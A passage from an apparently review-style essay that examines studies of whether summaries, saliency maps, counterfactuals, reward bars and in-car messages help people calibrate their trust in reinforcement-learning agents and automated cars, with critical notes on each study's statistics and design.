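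After the last round, participants chose whether they or the trained agent would play for a bonus. Delegation was highest among those who had seen contrasting clips, but the difference was significant only compared with random boards (p = 0.02). It was marginal compared with replays (p = 0.068) and notices (p = 0.078). All three tests were one-sided, which makes it easier to reach significance. Delegating helps only if the agent would outscore the person, so more delegation isn't necessarily better. On average, participants in every group rated the agent as less skilled than themselves.

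Among people who saw contrasting clips, those who delegated had better agents than those who played the game themselves (p = 0.006), which is a better sign of calibration. The other groups did not show this difference. People who saw contrasting clips also ended up with better agents on average than those who saw random boards or only a notice, because they had accepted better updates.

### Summaries in words

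Viewers of clips have to work out an agent's pattern of behaviour themselves, but language models can now describe it for them. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) turned 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into text and asked GPT-4 Turbo to summarise its policy. They then compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in a study of 192 people, using agents that had to find a key and unlock a door.

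People much preferred the written summary, and 75.5% thought it was the better way to understand the agent. But when they were asked which of three short videos showed the agent in the summary, readers and viewers did not differ significantly in accuracy for any of the three agents. For an agent that could see only nearby squares, readers were significantly more confident in their answers but not significantly more accurate. If the same happened with a car, a written summary could make a driver more confident in her judgment of it without improving that judgment.

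Clips can mislead through selection, but they show things the agent did, while text can also describe things that never happened. When six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning checked the summaries against videos, the points in the summaries earned 82% of the possible marks for accuracy. According to one summary, the agent often checked for walls in nearby squares, but none of the students who watched that agent could confirm this. A newer language model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but most users have no easy way to find the ones that remain.

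*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends summaries to teams of agents. In its study, 20 people rated a new kind of team summary as slightly more complete than the standard one, and no different in other respects.

### Summaries for a user who can interrupt

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, designed summaries for supervisors. In their model, a person can stop the agent at any step and take control for a fixed time, but each takeover carries a penalty. The supervisor therefore needs to know where the agent is weak more than what it does elsewhere. Their example is a car that keeps changing lanes for no reason on an open road. Even if this is common, it affects neither safety nor journey time, so a supervisor gains little from knowing about it.

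They proposed three ways of scoring a summary and tested one with users. This score uses a simple program as a stand-in for the viewer. The program learns from a summary's clips and then predicts the agent's actions in states it hasn't seen, and the summary scores well if the predictions are good. A search algorithm combines and replaces clips to find a high-scoring set. The score is a slightly odd choice, because it rewards predicting the agent everywhere, including on the open road, where Menkes and colleagues say it hardly matters. It also assumes that people generalise from clips roughly as the program does.

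The study used a simulated car with a deliberate flaw. In three of the four lanes it followed a well-trained policy, but in the leftmost lane it could only do one thing, either accelerate or slow down. Each of the 160 participants saw either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary made up of five episodes. They then looked at ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair in which they would take over. In five of the pairs, the car was about to act badly in one of the scenes.

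People who had seen the high-scoring summary chose correctly more often than those who had seen the low-scoring one (p = 0.02). This is direct evidence about resolution, because the question asked where a single policy would fail rather than which of two policies was better. But every participant saw a summary, so the difference may have arisen because the low-scoring clips misled people, not because the high-scoring ones helped. A weakness confined to one lane is also unusually easy to learn. If the car had failed only in low sun, five clips might not have been enough to reveal the pattern.

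In an earlier pilot, participants paid too much attention to crashes. They had to recognise an agent from its summary, and if the summary contained a collision, they tended to match it with any scene that contained one, regardless of the cars' speeds and lane changes. Someone supervising a car on the road might likewise remember that it had crashed but not that it had been in the left lane.

The main study also made people choose which scene in each pair they would take over in. They could not answer "neither", so the study did not measure needless takeovers, which Menkes and colleagues' own model penalises. Someone who had learned to distrust the car in the left lane would have scored well even if she would also have taken over in the other three lanes.

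## Do explanations of single decisions calibrate trust in reinforcement-learning agents?

Someone who has watched clips of a car failing in the left lane has to guess why it failed. The cause may have been the lane, the car's speed or a van alongside, and each guess leads to a different rule for when to take over. A *local explanation*, an account of why a controller took one particular action, could replace this guesswork. For example, a driver who learns that her car braked for a shadow has reason to trust it less in low sun but no less under cloud, which improves the resolution of her trust. But she still wouldn't know whether braking was right if she learned only that the controller had estimated a higher reward for braking.

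### Highlighting what affects the output

To make a saliency map, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the screen and measure how far the network's output moves. The network gives each action a score, and a higher score makes the action more likely. If u is the list of scores for the original picture and u′ the list for the blurred one, then:

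saliency = ½ × sum of (u − u′)²

Suppose a Breakout agent scores left, right and stay at 4, 1 and 1. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 2, 3 and 1. The ball's saliency is half the sum of the squared changes, ½ × (4 + 4 + 0) = 4. Blurring only a brick in the corner changes the original scores to 3.9, 1 and 1.1, which gives a saliency of 0.01. The program repeats this across the whole screen, then colours the ball brightly and leaves the brick dark.

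Greydanus and colleagues used these maps to expose a flaw they had planted. They trained an agent to copy an expert's moves in Breakout, and added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that indicated the expert's most likely move. A control agent saw random hint pixels, so it had to rely on the game itself. Both agents scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. But the maps showed that the first agent had learned to rely on the hints, so it would presumably play badly without them.

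Thirty-one students watched the two agents play, first without saliency maps and then with them. Without the maps, 11 students thought the control agent had the more robust strategy and 15 chose the flawed one. With the maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the flawed one. Five couldn't tell either time. This result is encouraging because the maps helped people detect a weakness that ordinary play would not have shown them.

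This is a fairly easy case, however, because the hint pixels have no role in Breakout, so a bright spot there is obviously suspicious. If an agent misjudged the ball's speed, the map would highlight the ball, just as it would for a good agent. All the students saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice, so some students may have changed their minds because they had a second look.

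Maps did less for people who had to predict an agent's next move. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, built maps of whole objects. They paint over one object with the background colour and see how the action value changes:

influence = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

Forty people watched clips of a Pac-Man agent, each of which stopped just before the agent had to choose a direction. Half of them then saw three ordinary frames from the clip, and the other half saw saliency maps of the same frames, which show how much each object changes the value of a move. For example, if moving right is worth 60 points with a ghost on the screen and 75 without it, the ghost's influence is −15. People who saw the maps predicted the next move correctly 58.0% of the time, and people who saw ordinary frames did so 56.5% of the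 time. The difference was not significant.

The maps replaced the ordinary frames, so people who saw them could not see the walls or easily tell objects apart. The tie is therefore more impressive than it looks, but the experiment did not test what happens when a user sees both. The results for individual clips are more informative. In one clip, 75% of people with ordinary frames expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, as a human player might. Of those with maps, 60% expected it to carry on down towards some pellets, which it did. In another clip, ordinary frames led to better predictions. The maps may help most when an agent does something that a person wouldn't, but a user can't know beforehand when that will happen.

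### Why a bright patch is not a cause

A saliency map shows where changing the picture changes the agent's output, but people tend to infer more than that. When a Pong agent's map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had memorised a series of moves that beat one predictable opponent. This was a reasonable guess, which they could have tested by changing the opponent.

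Atrey and colleagues, whose mirrored Breakout screens cast doubt on the tunnel explanation, ran two further tests of this kind in Amidar. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent was using the score to keep its place on a memorised route. They altered the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it at one number or changing it at random. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the score's saliency changed over time in nearly the same way as in the normal game. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so someone watching the saliency maps could not have told which alterations reduced the reward most.

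The other test examined the impression that enemies close to the player were more salient than distant ones, as if the agent had learned to look out for them. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's saliency was only weakly and inconsistently related to its distance, and moving an enemy closer had almost no effect on its saliency.

A driver who saw a cyclist highlighted on her dashboard would probably conclude that the car had detected the cyclist and would keep clear. The highlight is evidence only that the cyclist affects the network's output, which would also be true if the car were about to swerve the wrong way. Atrey and colleagues recommend treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers then test by altering the game, but a driver cannot run such tests.

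According to Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), adding saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS summaries of Pac-Man also did not help people understand the agents' strategies. Their paper, *GANterfactual-RL*, proposes a different kind of explanation.

### Changing the picture until the action changes

A *counterfactual state* is a situation changed just enough that the agent would act differently. In an example from Huber and colleagues, Pac-Man does not take the shortest path to a pill in the corner. The agent may have failed to find the path, or it may be avoiding a ghost. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and Pac-Man heads straight for the pill, so it was probably avoiding the ghost. A saliency map could have highlighted the ghost but not shown how it affected Pac-Man's choice.

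To produce these pictures, Huber and colleagues let an agent play and sort the frames by the action it chose. They then train a *generator*, a network that redraws a frame from one group so that it looks as if it belongs to another, much as some image-editing networks turn horses into zebras. A second network penalises the generator if the new frame doesn't look like a real one, or if it seems to lead to the wrong action. To discourage needless changes, the generator must also be able to undo its own work. If s is the original frame, a the action the agent chose, a′ the alternative, and G(s, a′) the frame redrawn for a′, training reduces the difference between the original and the frame after it has been redrawn and drawn back:

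reconstruction error = | s − G(G(s, a′), a) |

The second network only approximates the agent, so a redrawn frame may not have the intended effect on the agent itself. When Huber and colleagues fed such frames to three Pac-Man agents, 46% to 59% of the frames produced the intended action, compared with 20% to 28% for an older method by Olson and colleagues. Roughly half of the new method's explanations were false, because the agent would not have made the move they attributed to it, and users had no way of knowing which ones.

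### Better understanding, no better choices

Huber and colleagues tested both methods with 81 people recruited online. The three agents each learned from a different reward. The first was rewarded with the game's normal score, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most points. The second earned points only for power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived. Everyone saw five important states for each agent and the action it took in each. One group saw nothing else. The other two could move a slider under each picture to turn it gradually into a counterfactual state, made by either the old method or the new one.

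In the first task, participants selected up to two objects that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. They earned a point for each agent if they selected the right object and no wrong ones, for a maximum of 3. People without explanations averaged 0.80, people with the older method 1.18, and people with the new method 1.65. People with the new method scored significantly higher than those without explanations (p = 0.001) and those with the older method (p = 0.038).

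The size of the improvement is slightly uncertain. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group and excluded 7 from the group with the new method, 2 from the group with the old one, and nobody from the group without explanations. People could be excluded for never looking at the counterfactual pictures, which only some groups were shown, so those who remained in these groups may have been more conscientious on average. Still, the difference is large, and people learned a lot from the explanations even though they were so often false.

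The second task measured trust. For each pair of agents, participants chose which should play on their behalf if the goal was to score more points, and which if the goal was to survive longer. Five of these choices counted. People who had seen counterfactual states chose no better than people who hadn't. A one-sided test of whether the new method beat no explanation gave p = 0.852, so people who saw the new explanations tended, if anything, to choose slightly worse.

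Huber and colleagues suggest that users must both understand an agent's strategy and know which strategy suits the goal. In Pac-Man, an agent that takes risks to eat blue ghosts can score more in less time than one that survives longer, because those ghosts are worth so many points. People often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more. A participant could therefore correctly identify which agent avoided ghosts and which hunted them, but still choose the wrong one for scoring points.

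This explanation is plausible, although the study didn't test it directly. All the participants had read the rules, played the game and passed a quiz, so they knew how Pac-Man worked, but not necessarily which strategies score highest. If Huber and colleagues are right, telling people how much each strategy usually scores should turn their better understanding into better choices. The same would apply to cars, because a counterfactual picture might show a passenger what made her car overtake but not how often such manoeuvres end badly.

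People given the older method's explanations were significantly less satisfied than people given none (3.20 against 3.77 on a five-point scale), even though they had scored higher on understanding. The new method did not raise satisfaction either. Some participants complained of visual glitches in the redrawn frames, and Huber and colleagues think that interpreting the pictures also took extra mental effort. A designer would have dropped the explanations based on satisfaction but kept them based on understanding, and neither measure would have shown that people's choices of agent had not improved.

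### Splitting up the expected reward

An agent's strategy depends on what it earns reward for, so another approach is to show the user that directly. *Reward decomposition* divides an action value into separate predictions for each type of reward. In place of one total, the network learns one value for speed, another for lane position and so on, and the interface draws them as bars. Here are invented figures for a car behind a slow lorry:

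| Expected reward from | Staying behind | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 35 | 60 |
| Keeping to the right-hand lane | 15 | 5 |
| Collisions | −2 | −10 |
| Total | 48 | 55 |

The car overtakes because it expects 25 more points for speed, which outweighs 10 fewer for lane position and 8 fewer for collision risk. A passenger might disagree with that trade-off, which she could not have seen from the totals alone. In Lee and See's terms, she learns something about the controller's purpose from the bars. But they show only what the controller predicts, which may be too optimistic, as it was for the Amidar agent. Engineers must also design the network to make these separate predictions from the start, whereas Huber and colleagues' method can be applied to an agent that has already been trained.

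In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) combined reward bars with short videos of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Their program pauses a simulated car, makes it take its second-best action, then lets it drive under its own policy for seven steps. The viewer sees the original car and a red copy of it move apart. The videos show the outcome of a different action in the same situation, whereas a counterfactual state shows a changed situation in which the agent would act differently.

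The cars earned points for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane, in proportions that differed between cars. Participants watched four scenes for each of three cars and judged which of two rewards, such as speed or lane changes, counted more for that car. The first experiment gave each of 115 people one type of explanation, while the second gave 49 people all three types in turn. Participants rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale.

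| Explanation | Correct, first experiment | Satisfaction | Correct, second experiment | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only clips of the car | 31% | 5.40 | not tested | not tested |
| Videos of the alternative | 42% | 4.90 | 40% | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 | 48% | 5.06 |
| Both | 64% | 5.29 | 63% | 5.04 |

In both experiments, people did significantly better with the combined explanation than with either explanation alone. Amitai and colleagues' sample question offers two answers, so a guess would be right half the time. By that standard, only the combined explanation beat guessing, though they describe the single explanations as better than guessing too.

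Neither satisfaction nor confidence differed significantly between types of explanation. In the first experiment, average confidence was 4.04 out of 5 among people who saw only the videos and 4.03 among those who saw both explanations, although those who saw both were right 1.5 times as often. People could not judge from their confidence whether they had understood the car. When a second group of 49 participants ranked the three types, 28 put the videos first and 26 put the combination last, although the combination had helped them most. One of them found it "too confusing".

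The extra effort may be a real drawback, not just a matter of taste. In a study cited by Amitai and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues gave people saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither for an agent in a simple strategy game. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. But they also found signs that taking in several explanations raised people's mental load. A driver who has to decide within a second or two whether to brake can't study two displays at length, as someone answering a questionnaire can.

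A participant in the highway study could answer every question correctly, and so know exactly what each car had learned to prefer, but still have no idea how often it crashed. The bars covered the three rewards for driving style and had no separate bar for collisions.

### Giving a reason

People usually explain an action by saying what it was for. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, by Madumal, Miller and colleagues, generates such reasons from an engineer's diagram of which quantities in the game affect which others. In StarCraft II, for example, workers can build supply depots, depots allow more army units, and army units destroy enemy units and buildings. The program estimates the strength of each link from the agent's experience during training.

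To explain an action, the program follows the chain from the action to the reward, but reports only the first and last links to avoid overwhelming the user. If the user asks why the agent didn't build barracks, the program also compares the current state with one in which barracks would have been the better choice. For example, if the agent has one supply depot and would need three before barracks made sense, the explanation is that it prefers to build depots because it has too few, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

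In the study, each of the 120 people saw causal explanations, a more detailed version of them, simpler explanations that name one relevant quantity, or no explanations. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight clips, earning 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know". Average scores were 10.90 with causal explanations, 10.20 with the detailed version, 8.97 with the simpler kind and 8.53 with none. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, so people without explanations had learned almost nothing useful from watching. Causal explanations were significantly better than none (p = 0.006), and the extra detail did not help.

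Trust did not change significantly on any of the four ratings, which asked how confident people were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. The abstract misleadingly lists trust among the measures on which causal explanations did better. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that their agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". The study did not compare people's trust with how well the agent played, so it can't show whether their trust should have changed.

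Causal explanations might lead users to think that the agent has a sensible reason for every move, and the prediction test would not reveal this risk. The explanations describe what an action is good for in the game, according to a diagram that an engineer drew, not how the network arrived at it. If the agent built a depot because of a quirk of its training, the program would still produce a sensible strategic reason. The diagram must also fit the task. The causal model predicted the agent's next action about 95% of the time in StarCraft II, which the researchers had cut down to four actions and nine quantities, but only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot.

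### The format people prefer

Explanations in words are easy to read but not necessarily the most useful. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, explained a simulated motorway car's policy to 231 people in four formats. They explained the whole policy rather than a single decision, and a person had specified its rules, so the car was not a learned controller. The study is still useful here because all four formats contained the same information. The formats were a decision tree drawn as a diagram of yes-or-no questions, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of that paragraph, and a few lines of code.

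Tambwekar and Gombolay had participants predict the car's next few moves in four short scenes and rate their confidence from 0.2 to 1, then repeat the task with an explanation. Each correct answer added the confidence rating to the person's score, and each wrong answer subtracted it. Someone who was wrong at a confidence of 0.8 without the explanation and right at 0.6 with it would go from −0.8 to 0.6, an improvement of 1.4. This score rewards confidence only when people are right, so it comes closer to measuring calibration than a plain hit rate does. It does not test whether people can judge if the car's behavior is safe.

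Out of four questions, people with the tree got over one more right than people with either text. On the measure that includes confidence, they improved by 2.5 points more than people with the simplified text. But participants rated both texts as significantly more usable than the tree. Tambwekar and Gombolay had written the simplified text to be easier to understand, yet the people who used it made the worst predictions relative to those with the tree.

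The same may happen with explanations written by language models, since these are also text. In the 2025 SySLLM study, people likewise preferred a written summary to clips but did not recognise the agent more accurately with it.

Before the predictions, each participant watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. Both videos came from the same policy, so the crash was weak evidence about how well the car drove in general. Even so, which video people had seen significantly affected their attitude to the car and its explanation, but Tambwekar and Gombolay list no significant effect of the video or the format on trust ratings.

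### Showing that a situation is unfamiliar

All these methods explain what a controller does. Someone deciding whether to rely on it has a more direct question, which is whether it can cope with the present situation. Druce and colleagues designed an interface for their brittle Amidar agents to answer this, and it displays two numbers as the game goes on. One is the gap between the reward the agent predicts and the reward it actually goes on to collect. The other is the distance from the present state to the most similar state in training:

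distance = smallest value of ‖F(s*) − F(s)‖²

Here s is the current state, s* ranges over the stored training states, and F turns a state into the list of features the network computes just before its output. If F gives (3, 1) for the current state, and (3, 2) and (0, 0) for two training states, the squared distances are 1 and 10, so the distance is the smaller of the two, 1.

The two numbers are most useful together. A small prediction error in a familiar state may mean only that the agent has memorised that state, while a small error far from the training states suggests that it has learned something more general. A large error far from the training states is a warning. The screen also explains the numbers in a sentence or two. Another panel shows how the agent would do if someone added a piece of track, marked a segment as already crossed, or moved the player. The border is green if the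 agent would still earn over 75% of its normal reward and red if not.

Neither number would be easy to use in a car. The program can compute the prediction error only by playing the game to its end, so the error wouldn't be available when a driver needs it. Druce and colleagues suggest using the error so far instead. The distance depends on features the network has learned. If a car's network had never learned to represent snow, a snowy road might produce almost the same features as a dry one, and the display would show the snowy road as familiar.

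Eighteen people tested the interface. They watched three agents play, either with the full display or with only the game, and then rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Acceptance was significantly higher with the display, at 4.02 against 2.67 (p = .03). Average trust was 3.32 with the display and 2.60 without it, but Druce and colleagues report that this difference was not significant (p = .058), although they claim in the abstract that both trust and acceptance increased significantly. Their figures also imply that the test for trust was one-sided; a two-sided test would give about .12.

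The acceptance statements were about the interface, for example whether it would help someone understand how the agent would play in different conditions, so it is unsurprising that people rated an interface with explanations higher than one that only showed the game. People who had the full display also received about 15 minutes of training with many examples, while the others received less than five minutes. The extra training may account for part of both differences.

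Participants also looked at 36 paused games and predicted how well each agent would do, which was the closest the study came to testing calibration. People with the display predicted only slightly better, a result Druce and colleagues call inconclusive. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a useful improvement.

It is also unclear whether trust should have risen. If the interface exposed the agents' brittleness as intended, people should have trusted an agent less where its panel showed a red border, and perhaps more where it showed a green one. A single trust rating at the end combines these two effects, so the researchers would have needed a rating for each altered board to compare with the agent's score on that board.

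## What do explanations do to trust in an automated car?

People who tested the Amidar interface could study a paused game for as long as they liked. In a car, the driver has to divide attention between the explanation and the road. Researchers have mostly asked whether explanations make people trust the car more, and have seldom established how much trust the car deserved.

### Four kinds of message

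An automated car's messages can describe what the car is doing ("braking"), why ("pedestrian crossing"), what its sensors have detected (an outline around each person and vehicle on a screen), or the controller's confidence that it can cope. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as information that serves as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. "Braking" alone doesn't meet this definition, but researchers often test it alongside messages that do.

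When an automated car displays the message "braking", the driver can check it almost at once because she feels the car slow down. A message that gives the reason, such as "pedestrian crossing", helps her judge whether braking was sensible and gives her some idea of when the car will brake again. A screen that outlines detected objects is most useful for showing what the car has missed. If a child at the kerb has no outline, the driver has reason to take over before the car does anything wrong. An outline around the child is weaker evidence that the driver can rely on the car, because the car could detect the child and still not stop.

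A confidence figure is most directly relevant to how far a driver should trust the controller in the situation ahead. A display that read 99% on ordinary roads and 81% in roadworks would show Anna the 18-point difference that her trust didn't reflect.

### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared what they call "how" messages, which describe the car's action, with "why" messages, which give the reason for it. Sixty-four students aged 18 to 27 drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. They did the driving themselves, but the car braked automatically if it was about to hit something, such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before the car braked, a voice told one group "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead", and a third "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". A fourth group heard nothing.

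The closest measure to trust was a rating of how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. People who heard a reason, with or without a description of the action, rated the car 24.32 on average, against 21.35 for the others (p < 0.05). These scores seem to be totals out of 40. The difference is modest, and calling a car "dominant" doesn't imply trusting it.

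The number of times drivers ran over the edge of the road was the only one of six driving measures that changed significantly. Drivers who heard only the car's action ran over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing nothing. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, which was still their job.

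That could be true, but one measure in six may differ by chance. The reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, which would not be significant after the usual correction for testing six measures. Koo and colleagues also conclude that the combined message made people feel worse even though they drove most safely with it. This is in doubt because they say that higher scores mean more positive feelings, yet the group they describe as feeling worst scored higher (15.57) than the group they describe as feeling best (11.75).

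### Seven seconds before or one second after

If an automated car explains an action beforehand, its supervisor has time to check the explanation against the road and to object, whereas a later explanation can only change what she expects next time. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested this difference with 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car that they never had to control. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and each drive included three unexpected events, such as a police car approaching. In one drive, the car gave no explanations. In another, a voice explained each action seven seconds beforehand, and in another, it explained each action within a second afterwards. In the remaining drive, the car explained what it intended to do and asked for permission.

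Participants rated their trust on six items from 1 to 7. They trusted the car more with advance explanations than with none (p = 0.013), with late ones (p = 0.018) or with requests for permission (p = 0.04). The average rating across early and late explanations was close to the average with no explanation, and the difference was not significant. Du and colleagues point out that this fits earlier work. Studies that found more trust or acceptance had explained the car's actions in advance. Körber and colleagues explained requests to take over only afterwards, and found that people felt they understood the car better but did not trust it significantly more.

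Each type of drive had different events, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. With advance explanations, the car slowed behind an oversized vehicle, took another route to avoid traffic, and stopped for a police car. With late explanations, it changed lanes because a truck had stopped abruptly, and this event may account for part of the difference in trust.

Riders had more control when the car asked for permission, but they rated it as less intelligent than the car that explained itself and went ahead (p = 0.041). Du and colleagues suspect that riders took the question as a sign that the car couldn't decide for itself. If a car asks only when it is unsure, that conclusion is roughly right, and trusting the car a little less at that moment would be good calibration. But when participants ranked the four drives by trust, they placed the one with permission requests about level with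 the one with advance explanations. The ratings and rankings give conflicting evidence on whether the request reduced trust.

Neither workload nor anxiety changed significantly. Both were already low, with workload averaging 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, so explanations had little room to reduce them. The riders also had nothing else to do. A supervisor who has to watch the road might find the same explanations more of a burden, but that couldn't be tested in this study because the riders were told not to take over, and none did.

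A car also often can't give seven seconds' notice, and there is often no time for any explanation when a supervisor most needs one. At 100 km/h, a car covers almost 200 metres in seven seconds, so it would have to know about the event from that far away. This is realistic for a traffic jam, but a jaywalker may leave about one second, as in Koo and colleagues' experiment, and even a short sentence takes longer than that to say.

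### Showing how sure the car is

A display that is always on avoids this problem because the driver can look at it before anything happens. One such display, Helldin and colleagues' seven bars, lowered drivers' trust in the car but led to faster takeovers. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts this result with a study in which a simple humanlike symbol for uncertainty raised both trust and awareness of the situation.

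A good display could produce either of these seemingly contradictory results. Suppose drivers start out like Anna, expecting 90% success everywhere, and a display moves their trust to the true figures of 99% in ordinary situations and 81% in roadworks. Average trust rises by 0.75 × 9 − 0.25 × 9 = 4.5 points if three-quarters of the test drive is ordinary, and falls by 4.5 points if three-quarters of it is roadworks. The display improves calibration equally in both cases, so a change in average trust is a poor way to judge the display.

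*Automation Transparency*, a driving-simulator study, tested how drivers responded to a display of several levels of uncertainty. Drivers adjusted where they looked as the level changed, were more aware of the situation before critical moments, and took over more safely. These results are better evidence of calibration than a single trust rating. But the display also significantly increased drivers' workload and interfered with whatever else they were doing, and many people want an automated car so that they can do other things.

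An abstract bar or symbol also doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. Designers can instead draw information onto the driver's view of the road. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) tested such displays in two online studies, one with 280 people watching a simulation and one with 238 watching video from a real prototype. Colour conveyed uncertainty best. Showing the car's planned path raised trust, and showing where other road users were likely to go made people feel safer. Another experiment, cited in the 2026 paper, also found that people trusted the car more when they could see its planned path, but that seeing the predicted paths of other road users increased their mental load.

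Seeing the car's planned path should sometimes lower a driver's trust. If the line on the windscreen runs too close to a cyclist, a well-calibrated driver trusts the car less and takes the wheel. To test whether path displays improve calibration, researchers would have to include some bad paths.

In a simulator, the experimenter can make the confidence display correct. A real car has to estimate its own confidence, for example by measuring how much several separately trained networks disagree. If all of them were trained on recordings without snow, they may make the same mistake in a snowstorm, and the display will then show the driver full confidence.

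### Wrong explanations of faultless driving

The text of an explanation can be wrong as well. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, separated mistakes in explanations from mistakes in driving. They made 27 simulated scenes, each 10 to 30 seconds long, in which an automated car dealt with problems such as a pedestrian in fog, a flat tyre or a vehicle cutting across its path. Every scene had three versions with identical driving, and only the explanation differed. A line of text on the dashboard and a synthetic voice gave both the car's action and the reason for it. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the three versions were:

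- accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

The 232 participants came from across the United States and had an average age of 23.6. Each watched nine scenes in all three versions, in random order, and answered the same questions after every video. The researchers later dropped three of the 27 scenes because the car drove imperfectly in them, for example by breaking the speed limit in one.

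| After each video | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between neighbouring columns is significant (p < 0.001). When the text named the wrong action, people's confidence in the car's driving was a further 0.45 points lower if that action would have caused a crash than if it would not have.

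People were also less comfortable relying on the car in scenes they considered more dangerous. For a given level of danger, though, they were more willing to rely on it in scenes that were harder to drive. Kaufman and colleagues suggest this was because people doubted they could do better themselves.

Watching so many wrong explanations did not significantly change participants' trust in automated vehicles in general, measured before and after. But afterwards they felt they understood less about why such vehicles make their decisions. They seem, reasonably, to have blamed the car in the video for the errors rather than automated cars in general.

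The study shows that wrong explanations lowered trust, but it can't show whether accurate ones raised it, because every version of the videos included an explanation. Participants also saw the same scene with both right and wrong text, which made the errors easy to spot and may have revealed what the researchers were looking for. A passenger who rides through a junction once, half listening, may miss the same mistake.

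### When a wrong explanation is fair evidence

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that viewers' confidence in the car's driving fell when the driving had not changed. But viewers were asked about the car's ability, not its performance in that clip, and they had seen little evidence of that ability. By the formula behind the rule of three, nine faultless scenes exclude only failure rates above about 28%, at 95% confidence. Viewers could reasonably use whatever other evidence they had, so their drop in confidence was not necessarily a calibration error.

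A wrong explanation is evidence of bad driving if cars that drive badly produce more of them than cars that drive well. Suppose one car in 20 has a faulty perception system, which both steers the car and supplies the explanations. A faulty car gives a wrong explanation in 40% of scenes and a sound car in 2%. (These figures are invented.) After hearing one wrong explanation, a passenger should put the probability that her car is faulty at:

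(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.51

If a wrong explanation raises the probability that the car is faulty from 0.05 to a much higher value, a large fall in confidence is justified. But suppose a separate program writes the explanations and gets 10% of them wrong in any car, faulty or sound. A wrong explanation then leaves the probability at 0.05, and a passenger who loses confidence in the driving becomes less well calibrated. Most passengers can't know which design they are riding in, so some loss of confidence is sensible.

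The harm a wrong explanation does also depends on the kind of mistake. Confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist may do no harm when the car should brake for either, but it might in a scene where the two would move differently. An explanation that reads "merging right" while the car is braking in a straight line is more worrying. Either the text is wrong or the car has failed to carry out its plan, and a supervisor has no time to find out which. She may grab the wheel to prevent a merge that was never going to happen, so a wrong explanation can cause a dangerous takeover even when the controller drives perfectly.

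The videos don't show whether viewers reacted too strongly. The researchers wrote the errors into the explanations, so the errors had no connection to how well any controller perceived the road, and nobody knows how the car would have driven elsewhere. To test calibration, a study would need to use a car whose explanations sometimes go wrong on their own and count how often its driving goes wrong at the same time.

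Accurate explanations should also raise trust only if a bad driver would produce fewer of them. If a program can describe any street correctly whatever the car is about to do, its descriptions give a passenger no evidence of how well the car drives.

### How much to put on the screen

If some information helps passengers, adding to it might help further. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Transparency*, had 29 people ride through a simulated city three times, for about three minutes each. One ride showed nothing about the car's state, and another showed its speed and navigation on the centre console. The remaining ride added a blue line on the windscreen marking the car's path, and views of what its cameras and laser sensors detected. In every ride, the vehicle ahead slowed suddenly and a pedestrian stepped out.

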